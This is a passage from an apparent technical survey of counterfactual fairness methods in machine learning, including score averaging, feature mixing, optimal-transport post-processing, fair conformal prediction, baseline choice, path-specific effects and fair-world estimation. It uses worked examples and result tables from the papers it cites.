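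The averaging method uses the mean of neighbours with similar X and the same A, once for the person and once for the counterpart. Only ε varies among these neighbours, so each mean has a variance of 1/5 = 0.2, and the average of the two means has a variance of (0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.1. No fair predictor can avoid an error of 1.25 here, so the expected squared errors are about 1.50 for prediction from U and 1.35 for averaging.

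Most of that advantage comes from using ten training cases instead of five. With ten neighbours, prediction from U would have an expected error of 1.375. The remaining 0.025 comes from comparing people within groups, which removes the noise that A adds. For the same reason, statisticians analysing randomised trials adjust for known causes of the outcome.

### Mixing the features before the prediction

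A year earlier, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, had proposed combining the two people at the input. Their algorithm estimates the person's background factors u and generates the counterpart's features x′. It then builds a new record,

R = [s(x, x′), u],

where s is any symmetric function, meaning that swapping its inputs does not change its result. They use the mean. The woman with 55 points gets the record (60, 55), because the mean of 55 and 65 is 60 and her preparation is 55. Her counterpart gets the same record, so any predictor that takes R as its input is counterfactually fair.

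The university's existing classifier cannot use this record because it requires a test score and an entry for sex. The method therefore involves training a new predictor on records of this kind. An advantage is that the new predictor's parameters can be fit directly to the fair inputs.

Zuo and colleagues recommend the method because it uses all the available features, whereas Kusner and colleagues' approach discards those that the attribute influences. With an exact causal model, however, the mixed features contain no additional information, because x and x′ both follow from u and so does their mean. In the example, the mean of 60 is the woman's preparation plus five.

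What the mean can provide is the same information in a more convenient form. In their simulation, A equals 1 for 40% of people, U₁ and U₂ are standard normal variables, and

X = sin U₁ + cos(U₂A) + A + 0.1 and Y = 0.2X² + 1.2X + 0.2.

A linear regression on U₁ and U₂ had a mean squared error of 0.787. Adding the mean of the two versions of X reduced the error to 0.474, and the total effect was zero in both cases. The lowest error any fair predictor can achieve in this model is about 0.45, the variance in Y that remains when U₁ and U₂ are known. A linear model can't reproduce the sine and cosine from U₁ and U₂, but the mean of the features already includes them. A more flexible model trained on U₁ and U₂ could have achieved much of the same reduction in error.

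For real data, Zuo and colleagues had to learn the causal model. They used variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress each record into a few hidden factors and reconstruct the record from them. One version has a single set of hidden factors, and the other has separate sets for the features that sex influences and for the remaining features. The Adult rows below give accuracy. The Law School rows give the mean squared error in predicting first-year grades for 21,790 students, so lower is better.

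| Data and hidden factors | No correction | U alone | Mixed features | Total effect before | Total effect after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, single set | 81.4% | 76.0% | 79.5% | 0.234 | 0.013 |
| Adult, separate sets | 81.7% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.229 | 0.016 |
| Law School, single set | 0.866 | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| Law School, separate sets | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.869 | 0.134 | 0.108 |

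The corrected predictors lost little accuracy, but their total effects were not zero because the hidden factors and counterparts were only estimates. In the last row, the total effect fell by just a fifth. A competing method that penalises differences between people and their counterparts during training did slightly better there, with a total effect of 0.099.

Imperfect hidden factors may also explain why mixing beat prediction from U on these data. If the autoencoder's summary of a person is incomplete, the actual features add information it lacks. Some of that information may reflect the person's sex, and using it would raise both the accuracy and the total effect.

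*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* compares all three approaches using linear models and counterparts from a specified or fitted causal model. Its version of the mixing method uses only the mean features and leaves out u. Results are mean squared errors in the regression rows and accuracy in the classification rows.

| Task | No correction | U alone | Mixed features | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
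| Simulated regression | 0.377 | 1.112 | 0.832 | 0.826 |
| Law School grades | 0.758 | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| Simulated classification, 10 classes | 73.0% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 57.1% |
| Occupation from biography, 28 classes | 80.1% | – | 79.9% | 79.5% |

Averaging the scores came first only in the simulated regression, by a small margin, and came last in both classification tasks. The optimality theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the original classifier is the most accurate possible, and a linear model may not be. Training a model on fair inputs can fit its coefficients to those inputs, whereas averaging carries over any errors the original classifier makes. Averaging still has a practical advantage because it needs no training, and it was less than two percentage points less accurate than the alternatives.

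### When luck also affects the features

So far, background factors and sex have determined the test score exactly. But two equally prepared women may get different scores because one of them slept badly. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, from May 2026, includes such luck in the causal model. It treats U as a person's lasting ability and adds a noise term ε, so that the features depend on U, A and ε. It assumes that U can still be recovered from the features and the attribute together.

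The paper then defines the counterfactual by redrawing the person's luck, so the counterpart has the same ability but does not inherit a bad night. In the earlier sections, the counterpart kept every background factor. One reason for the change is that disturbances such as a distracting neighbour are not part of a student's ability.

If the counterpart's luck is drawn anew, a woman's counterpart could be any man with her ability, and his score has the same distribution as the scores of actual men with that ability. Counterfactual fairness then means that women's and men's scores have the same distribution at each level of ability, which is demographic parity within each level.

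The new requirement is weaker than requiring equal scores for a person and a counterpart with the same luck. A rule could give high scores to lucky women and unlucky men of equal ability and still meet it, as long as the two score distributions matched.

To satisfy the requirement, the post-processor compares people by rank. For a person with ability u, it takes these steps.

1. Find the person's rank r, the share of people in the same group and with the same ability whose scores are no higher.
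2. Look up the score at rank r in every group, again among people with that ability.
3. Average these scores, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

In symbols,

f_fair(x, a) = Σ_{a′} P(A = a′)·Q_{u,a′}(r), with r = F_{u,a}(f(x, a)).

F_{u,a} turns a score into a rank within group a at ability u, and Q_{u,a′} turns a rank back into a score in group a′. If f is the best unconstrained predictor and the scores vary continuously, the resulting predictor has the lowest squared error of any that meets this fairness requirement. The proof uses optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement, measured here by the squared distance the scores move.

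Suppose luck adds between −5 and 5 points to an applicant's score on the university's test, with every amount equally likely. Suppose also that another item in the file shows each applicant's preparation. Women with preparation of 55 get between 50 and 60 points, and men with the same preparation get between 60 and 70. A woman with 58 points has done better than 80% of equally prepared women. Her counterpart, the equally prepared man at the same rank, has 68 points. The classifier gives her 0.450 and him 0.786, so both receive the average, 0.618.

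Without luck, this procedure becomes Zhou and colleagues' weighted average. All women with preparation of 55 then have 55 points and a score of 0.378, and all men with that preparation have a score of 0.731. Since everybody in a group has the same score, the score at any rank is that same number:

Q_{u,a′}(r) = f(x_{a′}, a′) for every r,

where x_{a′} stands for the features that u and a′ produce. Substituting this into the formula gives Σ_{a′} P(A = a′)·f(x_{a′}, a′), which is 0.554 for preparation of 55. The paper's main theorem excludes groups in which everybody has the same score, but its appendix shows that averaging scores rank by rank remains valid for them.

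Few people share exactly the same ability, so the post-processor sorts them into bins of similar ability. It estimates the ranks and scores for each group within each bin from a calibration sample, which needs features and attributes but no outcomes.

Using more bins reduces the variation in ability within each bin but makes the estimated ranks less accurate. With L bins, ability within a bin varies by 1/L, which leaves unfairness of roughly that order. Each bin contains about n/L of the n people in the sample, so the estimated ranks have an error of about √(L/n). The two errors are equal when L = n^(1/3), and each is then about n^(−1/3). For 8,000 people in two equal groups, that suggests about 20 bins, each with 200 people from each group.

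The optimal-transport paper proves that unfairness and additional prediction error are both at most on the order of n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. It also proves that no estimator of the best fair predictor can achieve a better rate in the worst case, so choosing the bins differently wouldn't improve it. These guarantees assume bounded scores whose distribution changes smoothly with ability.

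A user can also apply only part of the correction. An equal mix of the original and fully corrected scores leaves a quarter of the unfairness and adds a quarter of the full correction's extra error, because both are measured by squared distance.

In the main simulation, a feature equals luck plus ability in one group and luck minus ability in the other. Ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is almost equal to the feature. The post-processor removed the unfairness, but its error was 101 times that of the unconstrained predictor. The ratio is large because the unconstrained predictor is nearly perfect here. The best possible fair predictor would have a ratio of 100, since it would predict luck correctly and miss only ability's positive or negative contribution.

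Predicting from ability alone gave a ratio of 111. Unlike the gap in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, this gap would persist with unlimited data, because a predictor that receives only ability cannot use luck. Luck affects the outcome, and a fair predictor may use it because it does not depend on the group. A method that enforced demographic parity across the whole population had a lower ratio, 85, and left a quarter of the original unfairness.

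On the Law School data, with race as the sensitive attribute, the results depended on how the researchers estimated ability. With estimates from a causal model, the post-processor removed 99% of the measured unfairness and raised the prediction error by 5%. Predicting from ability alone removed more unfairness but raised the error by 9%. With estimates from a variational autoencoder, the post-processor raised the error by only 0.2% but left 20% of the unfairness.

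In that last case, 77% of the overall gap between the groups' score distributions also remained. If estimated ability had been independent of race, making the distributions equal at every ability level would also have closed the overall gap. The autoencoder's estimate of ability therefore probably still contained information about race, which the post-processor treated as a legitimate difference between students.

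### Sets of predictions

Some predictors return a set of possible answers to show how uncertain they are. Conformal prediction guarantees how often the set includes the right answer, for instance at least 90% of the time. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* requires a person and their counterpart to receive the same set.

The standard method first measures how badly each possible answer fits. For a classifier, this misfit can be one minus the answer's predicted probability. The method then computes the misfit of the correct answer for each person in a calibration sample and finds a cut-off that about 90% of these values do not exceed. A new person's set contains every answer whose misfit is at or below the cut-off.

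Suppose the cut-off is 0.6. For the woman with 55 points, "finishes" has a misfit of 0.622 and "does not finish" has a misfit of 0.378, so her set contains only "does not finish". For her counterpart, the misfits are 0.269 and 0.731, so his set contains only "finishes".

The fair version combines the person's misfit with the counterpart's before setting the cut-off. It can use the mean, the maximum or the minimum, because none of these depends on which person comes first. Here the means are 0.446 for "finishes" and 0.554 for "does not finish". If the new cut-off were also 0.6, both applicants would receive both answers.

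The guarantee still holds because the calibration sample and the new person go through the same calculation, but they must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Exact fairness also requires exact counterparts, as it does for averaged scores.

For this measure of misfit, the mean version adds little to Zhou and colleagues' method. The mean of two misfits is one minus the mean of the two probabilities, so the sets are the same as those from an equal-weight average of the scores. The two methods' set sizes in the experiments are also close. The regression rows below give the average interval width, and the classification rows the average number of answers. "Union" means merging the standard sets for the two people.

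| Task | Standard | Union | Averaged scores | Mean misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | 2.03 | 3.25 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| Law School grades | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.96 | 3.11 |
| Simulated classification | 2.03 | 3.12 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Occupation from biography | 3.31 | 3.88 | 3.47 | 3.49 |

The target was 97.5% for the biographies and 90% for the other tasks. The standard sets of a person and their counterpart differed by 0.20 to 0.71 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). All three alternatives in the table reduced the difference to zero. The unions were larger than necessary, since they included the right answer about 94% of the time on the first three tasks.

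Fairness can be lost when no answer meets the cut-off. In that case, the researchers added the answer to which the original classifier gave the highest probability, and this answer may differ between a person and their counterpart. When the scores were combined by taking their maximum, this rule left an average difference of 0.038 in the simulated classification.

The paper lists needing no retraining and preserving the original predictor's accuracy as advantages of its method. It says averaging scores requires retraining, but Zhou and colleagues' algorithm takes a classifier that is already trained. The paper's method preserves accuracy because it leaves the single best prediction unchanged, including its unfairness. On the Law School data, that prediction still had a total effect of 0.723 after the sets had become fair. A law school that ranked applicants by predicted grade would treat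 them the same as before.

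## Correcting the features that the attribute has influenced

The university can also correct the inputs by choosing one group as the baseline and entering every applicant as a member of it. With men as the baseline, the woman with 55 points and her counterpart both get 0.731, the classifier's score for a man with 65 points. In symbols,

f₀(x, a) = f(x₀, 0),

where x₀ stands for the features that the person would have had as a man. The two scores match as long as the university calculates x₀ correctly.

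If the classifier is accurate, the corrected score is the chance the woman would have of finishing the degree if she were a man. It predicts the outcomes of actual applicants less accurately than the average of 0.554 does. Only 37.8% of women with preparation of 55 finish, so 0.731 is right for the men but almost double the true rate for the women. At this level of preparation, its expected squared error exceeds that of the average by (0.731 − 0.554)², or about 0.031.

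### Rewriting several features in order

Most records contain features that influence one another. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) gives the example of a lender who knows an applicant's education and salary. Sex influences both, and education also influences salary. The method takes men as the baseline and rewrites a woman's record in two steps.

1. **Education.** If she has more education than 60% of women, she gets the level that exceeds 60% of men.
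2. **Salary.** The method finds her salary's rank among women with her actual education. It then assigns her the salary at the same rank among men with the education from step 1.

The order matters because the new salary has to reflect the new education. Men's records stay as they are.

The method assumes that a person would keep the same rank if they belonged to the other group. No data can confirm this, since nobody can observe the same person in both groups. If the assumption is wrong, a woman and the man she would have been may get different scores. But Plečko and Meinshausen prove that the rewritten records still have the same distribution for women and men, so any classifier that uses only these records satisfies demographic parity. Their proof assumes that nothing in the model influences sex and that the lender knows the distributions exactly.

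The lender can keep its existing classifier, trained on the original data, and feed it the rewritten records, or it can train a new classifier on rewritten features and outcomes.

### Who chooses the baseline

With women as the baseline, the model would score both of the university's applicants as a woman with 55 points, and each would get 0.378. This is just as fair by the definition, but it can change who gets in. If the university admits everyone who scores at least 0.5, it admits applicants with preparation of 45 or more under a male baseline, but only those with 60 or more under a female baseline. If it fills a fixed number of places in order of score, the choice of baseline makes no difference here, because both scores rise with preparation. With several features, the two baselines can also rank people differently.

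Plečko and Meinshausen call the choice of baseline "somewhat arbitrary". In their example, a model that predicts whether people on parole will reoffend would predict fewer new offences with White people as the baseline than with Black people.

Correcting a feature with only a few possible values can also require random choices. Suppose 50% of the baseline group and 40% of the other group have a certain qualification. To make the groups match, the method has to give the qualification to one sixth of the people in the other group who lack it. Their records are identical, so it chooses among them at random. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that people might accept this as positive discrimination if the baseline is the advantaged group. Otherwise, one can rewrite the data once with each group as the baseline, predict the outcome in each version and average the two probabilities.

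*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) recommends using the group with the higher rate of favourable decisions as the baseline, in line with how United States law assesses adverse impact. A classifier that ignores an input returns the same score for every value of it. Barach is therefore wrong to object that, if the baseline were the population average, a decision could show a shift even if it used no protected information. This makes the case for using the advantaged group legal or moral, not statistical. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that somebody must decide which counterfactual worlds to consider before the definition can be applied.

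Sometimes no value of the attribute is a sensible baseline. If a prejudiced committee marks men up and women down, neither group's results show what a neutral committee would have decided. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, had this problem in one experiment and averaged over both sexes instead. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) proposes giving the predictor every version of a feature, one for each value of the attribute. Each person's record then contains all the versions, so there is no need to choose a baseline.

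### Fair and unfair paths

So far, the correction has removed every change that sex made to a person's record, but some of those changes may be legitimate grounds for a decision. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared men and women within each department and found no significant difference. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

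In a causal graph, sex can influence admission along two paths. The direct path runs from sex to the decision and represents a committee that treats men and women differently. The indirect path runs from sex through the choice of department to the decision. Counterfactual fairness forbids influence along either path. Bhadane and colleagues prove that it implies demographic parity in this graph, so Berkeley's admissions would have been counterfactually unfair even if every department had ignored sex.

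*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* argues that applicants' freedom to choose a department does not settle whether the department path is fair, though many analysts think it does. Applicants had some say in where they applied but no control over the gender norms they grew up with. Bickel and his colleagues themselves wrote that socialisation and education steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

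A feature can also be acceptable in one decision but not in another. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that an athletics programme might not want men to benefit from greater physical strength, whereas an employer hiring for a physical job might reasonably consider strength. Some diseases occur mostly in one sex, and *SPARC* (2024) argues that a diagnostic model should be free to use that fact. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) observes that this approach leaves institutions to decide which paths are fair.

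Even the finding that Berkeley's direct path was absent depends on the assumption that nothing unrecorded affected both the choice of department and the decision. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that something like an applicant's state of residence might have affected both. Comparing men and women within a department could then hide discrimination or create the appearance of it. Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such hidden causes and concluded that the available data were not enough to determine whether the admissions were fair.

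### Path-specific effects

Changing the attribute along one path while holding it fixed along the others measures that path's contribution. In the Berkeley case, Pearl imagined that all the women kept their choice of department but wrote "male" on the application form. The resulting change in their admission rate would be the direct effect.

Suppose sex A influences an outcome Y both directly and through a feature M. Let a′ be the baseline value and a the other value. M(a′) is the value that M would take under the baseline, and Y_a(M(a′)) is the outcome with A = a on the direct path but M at its baseline value. Chiappa and Gillam define the average effects as

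direct effect = E[Y_a(M(a′))] − E[Y_{a′}]

indirect effect = E[Y_a] − E[Y_a(M(a′))].

Adding the two gives E[Y_a] − E[Y_{a′}], the whole average difference that the attribute makes.

In the university example, the outcome is the classifier's score and M is the test score. A man with preparation of 55 has a test score of 65 and a baseline classifier score of 0.731. Changing only the entry for sex lowers the classifier's score to 0.622, so the direct effect is −0.109. Lowering the test score to 55 as well brings it to 0.378, so the indirect effect is −0.245. In the reverse order, lowering the test score reduces the classifier's score from 0.731 to 0.5, an indirect effect of −0.231, and changing the entry for sex then reduces it to 0.378, a direct effect of −0.122. The order matters because the logistic function is not linear, and it would make no difference in a linear model without interactions.

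With more variables there are more paths, and a path-specific effect can cover any chosen set of them. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to calculate it by going through the variables from causes to effects, passing on the attribute's changed value along the chosen paths and its original value along all the others.

Path-specific counterfactual fairness turns this into a requirement for individuals. Chiappa and Gillam call a decision fair if it would have been the same in a world where the person's sensitive attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* writes this out for a graph in which sex influences the choice of department D and an applicant's funding F, and the choice of department also influences funding. Suppose that any influence through the choice of department is fair, and that the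 direct influence of sex on the score and on funding is unfair. The requirement is then

P(Ŷ(a′, F(a′, D(a)), D(a)) = y | F = f, D = d, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a, F(a, D(a)), D(a)) = y | F = f, D = d, A = a)

for all y and every a′. The department stays at D(a), the one the person actually chose, on both sides. On the left, funding is what somebody of the other sex would have received after choosing that department. If all paths are unfair, the department changes as well and the requirement becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues had already sketched a path-dependent version of their definition in an appendix, also with Berkeley as the example.

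Path-specific effects are averages, so opposite biases can cancel out, as Bhadane and colleagues show with one department that favours men and another that favours women.

If the direct path is the only unfair one, attribute-flip averaging is enough. It failed in the university's case because the coached test score was also unfair.

Splitting the influence by path can also make a dispute about one person's score more precise. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented mortgage applicant, Amina, whom a bank gives a 0.3 chance of repaying. In a world where gender had no influence, the chance would be 0.97. The method divides the difference of −0.67 into the parts that come from her degree subject, from not having a leadership job, and from everything else. The bank could defend the parts that run through her career as legitimate, but it would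 still have to explain the rest. The calculation also separates the effect of giving the existing model corrected features from the effect of retraining it on corrected data. Correcting the inputs alone achieves only the first. The division depends on the causal graph, which somebody has to specify.

### Removing only the unfair part

Chiappa and Gillam's method corrects the features along the unfair paths and leaves the fair influence in place. They introduce it with a linear model:

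M = θ^m + θ^m_a·A + θ^m_c·C + ε_m

L = θ^l + θ^l_a·A + θ^l_c·C + θ^l_m·M + ε_l

Y = θ^y + θ^y_a·A + θ^y_c·C + θ^y_m·M + θ^y_l·L + ε_y.

C is a characteristic such as age that sex does not influence, M and L are two features that sex does influence, and Y is the outcome. Each θ is a coefficient estimated from data, and each ε is a noise term that contains whatever is particular to the individual. The direct influence of sex on Y and any influence that passes through M are unfair, but the direct influence of sex on L is fair.

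For a university that predicts first-year marks, M could be the coached test score and L the weekly hours of advanced mathematics an applicant took at school. Suppose women choose to take one hour more than men with the same test score, and leave C out. With invented numbers, the model is

M = 60 − 10A + ε_m

L = 1 + A + 0.05M + ε_l

Y = 10 − 2A + 0.5M + 4L + ε_y.

A woman with 55 points and five hours of mathematics has a predicted mark of 10 − 2 + 27.5 + 20 = 55.5. The correction takes four steps.

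1. **Recover the noise terms.** Her test score is five points above the women's average of 50, so ε_m = 5. The equation for L predicts 1 + 1 + 2.75 = 4.75 hours, so ε_l = 0.25.
2. **Remove the unfair coefficients.** Drop −10A from the equation for the test score and −2A from the equation for the mark. Keep the +A in the equation for mathematics.
3. **Rebuild the features in causal order.** Her test score becomes 60 + 5 = 65. Her hours of mathematics become 1 + 1 + 0.05·65 + 0.25 = 5.5, because a higher test score would have led her to take a little more.
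4. **Predict.** Her mark becomes 10 + 0.5·65 + 4·5.5 = 64.5.

(Chiappa and Gillam's text lists θ^l_a among the coefficients to remove, but their equation correctly keeps it.)

The correction adds nine points, which is exactly the size of the path-specific effect. In the general model, that effect is

θ^y_a + θ^m_a·(θ^y_m + θ^y_l·θ^l_m),

or −2 − 10·(0.5 + 4·0.05) = −9 here. In a linear model, one could therefore skip the rebuilding and subtract this number from every woman's prediction.

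A man with the same noise terms would have 65 points, 4.5 hours of mathematics and a predicted mark of 60.5. Her predicted mark is still four points higher than his because of her extra hour of mathematics. Full counterfactual fairness would have removed this difference as well.

Earlier path-specific methods restricted the model during training and then averaged over M and L when making a prediction, so they lost the details of the applicant's own test score and coursework. Chiappa and Gillam's correction keeps these details. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* objects that it is unclear in what sense the corrected prediction is optimal. In the linear example, the correction makes women's predicted marks nine points higher, on average, than the marks they will actually get, while men's are right, so if half the applicants are women, the predictions are 4.5 points too high overall.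 Averaging over both sexes along the unfair paths, instead of using men as the baseline, would lower every prediction by 4.5 points, which would remove the overall error without changing the ranking.

### When the relations are not linear

The first step of the linear method can leave information about sex in the noise term. Suppose that older men have had more coaching than younger men, but the model assumes the same advantage for all men. The model then attributes part of an older man's coaching to his own ability and includes it in the noise term. The rebuilt features carry this information about sex into the prediction.

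Chiappa and Gillam's general method replaces the linear equations with neural networks and gives each corrected feature its own latent variable, an unobserved quantity that represents what is particular to the person. In the example, the test score would depend on A, C and a latent variable H_m, and the hours of mathematics would depend on A, C, M and another latent variable H_l. The method can no longer calculate these variables by subtraction, so it has to estimate them from each applicant's record.

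It uses variational inference, a technique that replaces a probability distribution too complicated to calculate with the closest member of a simpler family. A separate network takes the record and returns a normal distribution over the latent variables, written q(H | V*). V* is the record without the outcome, since nobody knows a new applicant's outcome. Training adjusts all the networks together to increase

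E_q[log p(V, H)] − E_q[log q(H | V*)],

where V is the record with the outcome. This expression is never larger than the log-probability that the model assigns to the data, so increasing it pushes the model towards a better fit.

The latent variables can contain information about sex even when the model fits well. Chiappa and Gillam therefore add a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that compares the averages of many functions of a variable in two groups and is zero when the distributions match. The penalty pushes the networks to give women and men the same distribution of latent values. Chiappa and Gillam criticise Kusner and colleagues' latent-variable approach for lacking such a safeguard. The penalty does not guarantee correct counterfactuals, because the distributions could match even if the model paired individual women with the wrong men.

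To score a new applicant, the method repeats these steps several hundred times:

1. Draw latent values from the distribution that the network returns for the applicant.
2. Generate a new M from its latent value, with A set to the baseline.
3. Generate a new L from its latent value and the new M, with A at the applicant's actual value.
4. Calculate the probability of a positive outcome from the new features, with A set to the baseline on the direct path.

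The final score is the average of these probabilities, a Monte Carlo estimate. Chiappa and Gillam train the outcome model together with the other models, but the fourth step could use any classifier that accepts the same features.

### Results on three datasets

The first experiment used data on 4,526 Berkeley applicants. Since department explained the whole difference in admission rates between men and women in these data, Chiappa and Gillam altered some decisions to favour men and disadvantage women. A predictor that used both sex and department was right 71.6% of the time on the altered data. One that used only the fair influence of department was right 67.9% of the time, which was the target. Their method was right 67.1% of the time, about eight correct decisions short of the target on a test set of 1,026 people.

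The alterations had affected both sexes, so there was no baseline, and the method averaged over values of A drawn in proportion to the groups' sizes. Department choice needed no correction, so the method differed from population-weighted attribute-flip averaging only in passing the department through a latent variable. The experiment therefore mainly tested how much information the latent variable lost, not whether the method could correct a feature.

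On the Adult dataset, a harder test, Chiappa and Gillam treated the direct influence of sex on income as unfair, along with all influence through marital status. They counted influence through education or work as fair unless it also ran through marital status. They trained without the penalty for the first 5,000 steps and with a strong penalty after that. The last column of the table gives the discrepancy between women's and men's latent values for marital status, multiplied by 10,000.

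| Training steps | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, everybody corrected | Accuracy, only women corrected | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 82.80% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 80.05% | 6.73 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 80.87% | 2.97 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 76.44% | 3.19 |

After 5,000 steps, the corrected scores were almost as accurate as the uncorrected ones, but the latent values still carried a lot of information about sex. By 8,000 steps, the penalty had removed about 99% of the discrepancy and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The earlier approach of restricting the path-specific effect during training had reached 72%, so the results at 8,000 and 15,000 steps are a clear improvement.

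After 20,000 steps, the corrected model's accuracy had dropped sharply, to below the roughly 76% that a program would get by always answering "no", since about 24% of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000. The discrepancy had not improved since step 15,000. The latent distributions had become simpler during training, and Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether this was an unavoidable result of making them similar or a defect of this penalty. Users of the method therefore have to decide when to stop training, and accuracy alone is a poor guide because it was highest when the latent values contained the most information about sex.

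Men were the baseline, so their records did not need correcting. Leaving them unchanged raised accuracy by 1.5 points at 15,000 steps, since men's features no longer passed through the imperfect latent variables. But the model then scores men on their actual features and women on reconstructed ones, so reconstruction errors affect only women.

On German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants, the unfair paths were the direct one and those through checking account, savings and housing. The correction lowered accuracy by one percentage point after 2,000 steps, by 0.3 points after 4,000, and not at all after 8,000, when accuracy was 76% with or without it. The test set has 300 people, so one point is three people. The latent values were already similar for women and men before the penalty took effect, so there was little difference for it to reduce.

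Chiappa and Gillam report accuracy for all three datasets, and also the discrepancy between latent values for Adult and German Credit. They do not report how much of the path-specific effect remained in the scores. The results therefore show that the correction can be made with little loss of accuracy, but give only indirect evidence that it removed the effect.

### Repairing a group's inputs

An institution can also change a classifier's inputs without trying to work out what any individual's features would have been. *Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) describes such a method for organisations that buy a finished model and find that it performs worse for one group. The method needs only the classifier's outputs and a sample of people with known attributes and outcomes.

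The user picks a measure of the gap between the groups, such as the difference in their rates of positive predictions or in their error rates. The method then looks for a "counterfactual distribution", which Wang, Ustun and Calmon define as a distribution of features for the worse-off group that minimizes this gap. It starts with the group's actual records and repeatedly gives more weight to those that would shrink the gap if they were more common. For a gap in positive predictions, these are the records of people with above-average scores. When the gap stops shrinking, the method finds the way to turn the original records into the reweighted ones with the least total change. It then alters new records from that group in this way before they are classified, and leaves the other group's records alone.

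Copying the other group's distribution may not work, because the same features can predict different outcomes in the two groups. In one constructed example, copying widened the gap in false positive rates from 25.1 to 43.6 percentage points, while a counterfactual distribution eliminated it.

The repair nearly closed all three gaps on Adult. For example, the original classifier predicted a low income for 87.4% of women and 69.6% of men, and the repair reduced the women's figure to 68.8%. The gaps on COMPAS also shrank, although one fell only from 13.7 to 8.8 points. The effect on accuracy was not always small, although Wang, Ustun and Calmon describe it as minor. In the Adult example, the women's AUC (the probability that a random woman with a high income scores above a random woman without one) fell from 0.895 to 0.758.

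The word "counterfactual" has a different meaning here than in counterfactual fairness. To close the gap in predictions on Adult, the method raised the share of women recorded as married from 18% to 39%, compared with 63% among men. It raised the share with a master's degree or doctorate from 6% to 13%, although only 7% of men had one. The resulting features are a mixture that makes the classifier return the right number of positive predictions, rather than the features that the women would have had as men.

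Many distributions can close the same gap, but most do not give a person and their counterpart the same score. Suppose the university's classifier without the term for sex admits everybody with at least 60 points. Men need preparation of 50 to reach 60 points, and women need preparation of 60. The university could equalise the admission rates by raising every woman with between 50 and 60 points to exactly 60 and changing nobody else's points. A woman with 70 points would keep her score of 0.731, while her counterpart, a man with 80 points, would still get 0.881.

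The repair is also partly random, so two women with identical records can receive different new records and therefore different decisions. Wang, Ustun and Calmon acknowledge that a loan applicant might get a different result just by applying again. They say the method improves outcomes for the group it affects, but only on average, and even that depends on the chosen measure. On Adult, men had the higher false positive rate, so the repair altered men's records to make the classifier predict high incomes for fewer of them. If a positive prediction meant a loan, some men who would have received one would now be refused.

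## Predicting in a world without the unfair influence

The corrections so far start from a counterfactual about a person, namely what this woman's record would be if she were a man. A fair score can also start from a counterfactual about the world. In the first case, the woman with 55 points becomes a man with 65, and men still get coaching that women do not. In the second, she remains a woman, but coaching no longer depends on sex. She would have 65 points if everybody got coaching, but if nobody did, she and a man with the same preparation would both have 55.

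The two counterfactuals can give an applicant the same corrected test score. But changing the world also changes everyone else, and therefore the relation between test scores and outcomes that a classifier learns. The classifier's score is then her chance of finishing the degree in that changed world.

### The nearest fair world

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, treat discrimination as a path-specific effect along paths that somebody has judged unfair. Their "fair world" is a probability distribution over the same variables as the data. In it, the unfair effect lies within chosen bounds, and everything else stays as close to the data as possible. If p is the distribution of the data, the fair world p* is the distribution q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

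D(p‖q) = Σ_z p(z)·log(p(z)/q(z)), subject to ε_l ≤ PSE(q) ≤ ε_u.

Here z runs over all possible records, and PSE(q) is the unfair effect under q. Setting both bounds to zero removes the effect. A lower bound above zero would require the attribute to help a disadvantaged group, which is how Nabi and Shpitser would represent affirmative action.

Suppose half the university's students are women, 40% of the women and 60% of the men finish, and every path from sex to the outcome is unfair. In the nearest fair world, 50% of each group finish, and the divergence from the data is 0.020. A world in which 60% of each group finish would also be fair, but its divergence from the data is about twice as large, at 0.041.

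The bounds apply to a causal effect because a comparison of rates can miss discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser describe a hypothetical employer who discriminates against applicants with a criminal conviction. Among men, a conviction cuts the chance of being hired from 20% to 6%, and among women from 5% to 1%. Yet the employer hires 6.0% of all applicants with a conviction and 5.2% of those without one, because nearly all the men have a conviction, hardly any of the women do, and the employer prefers men.

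With a finite sample, Nabi and Shpitser find the fair world by constrained maximum likelihood. They choose the model parameters that make the observed data most probable, considering only parameters that keep the estimated unfair effect within the bounds. Maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the divergence between the data and the model.

### Why the method averages over people's features

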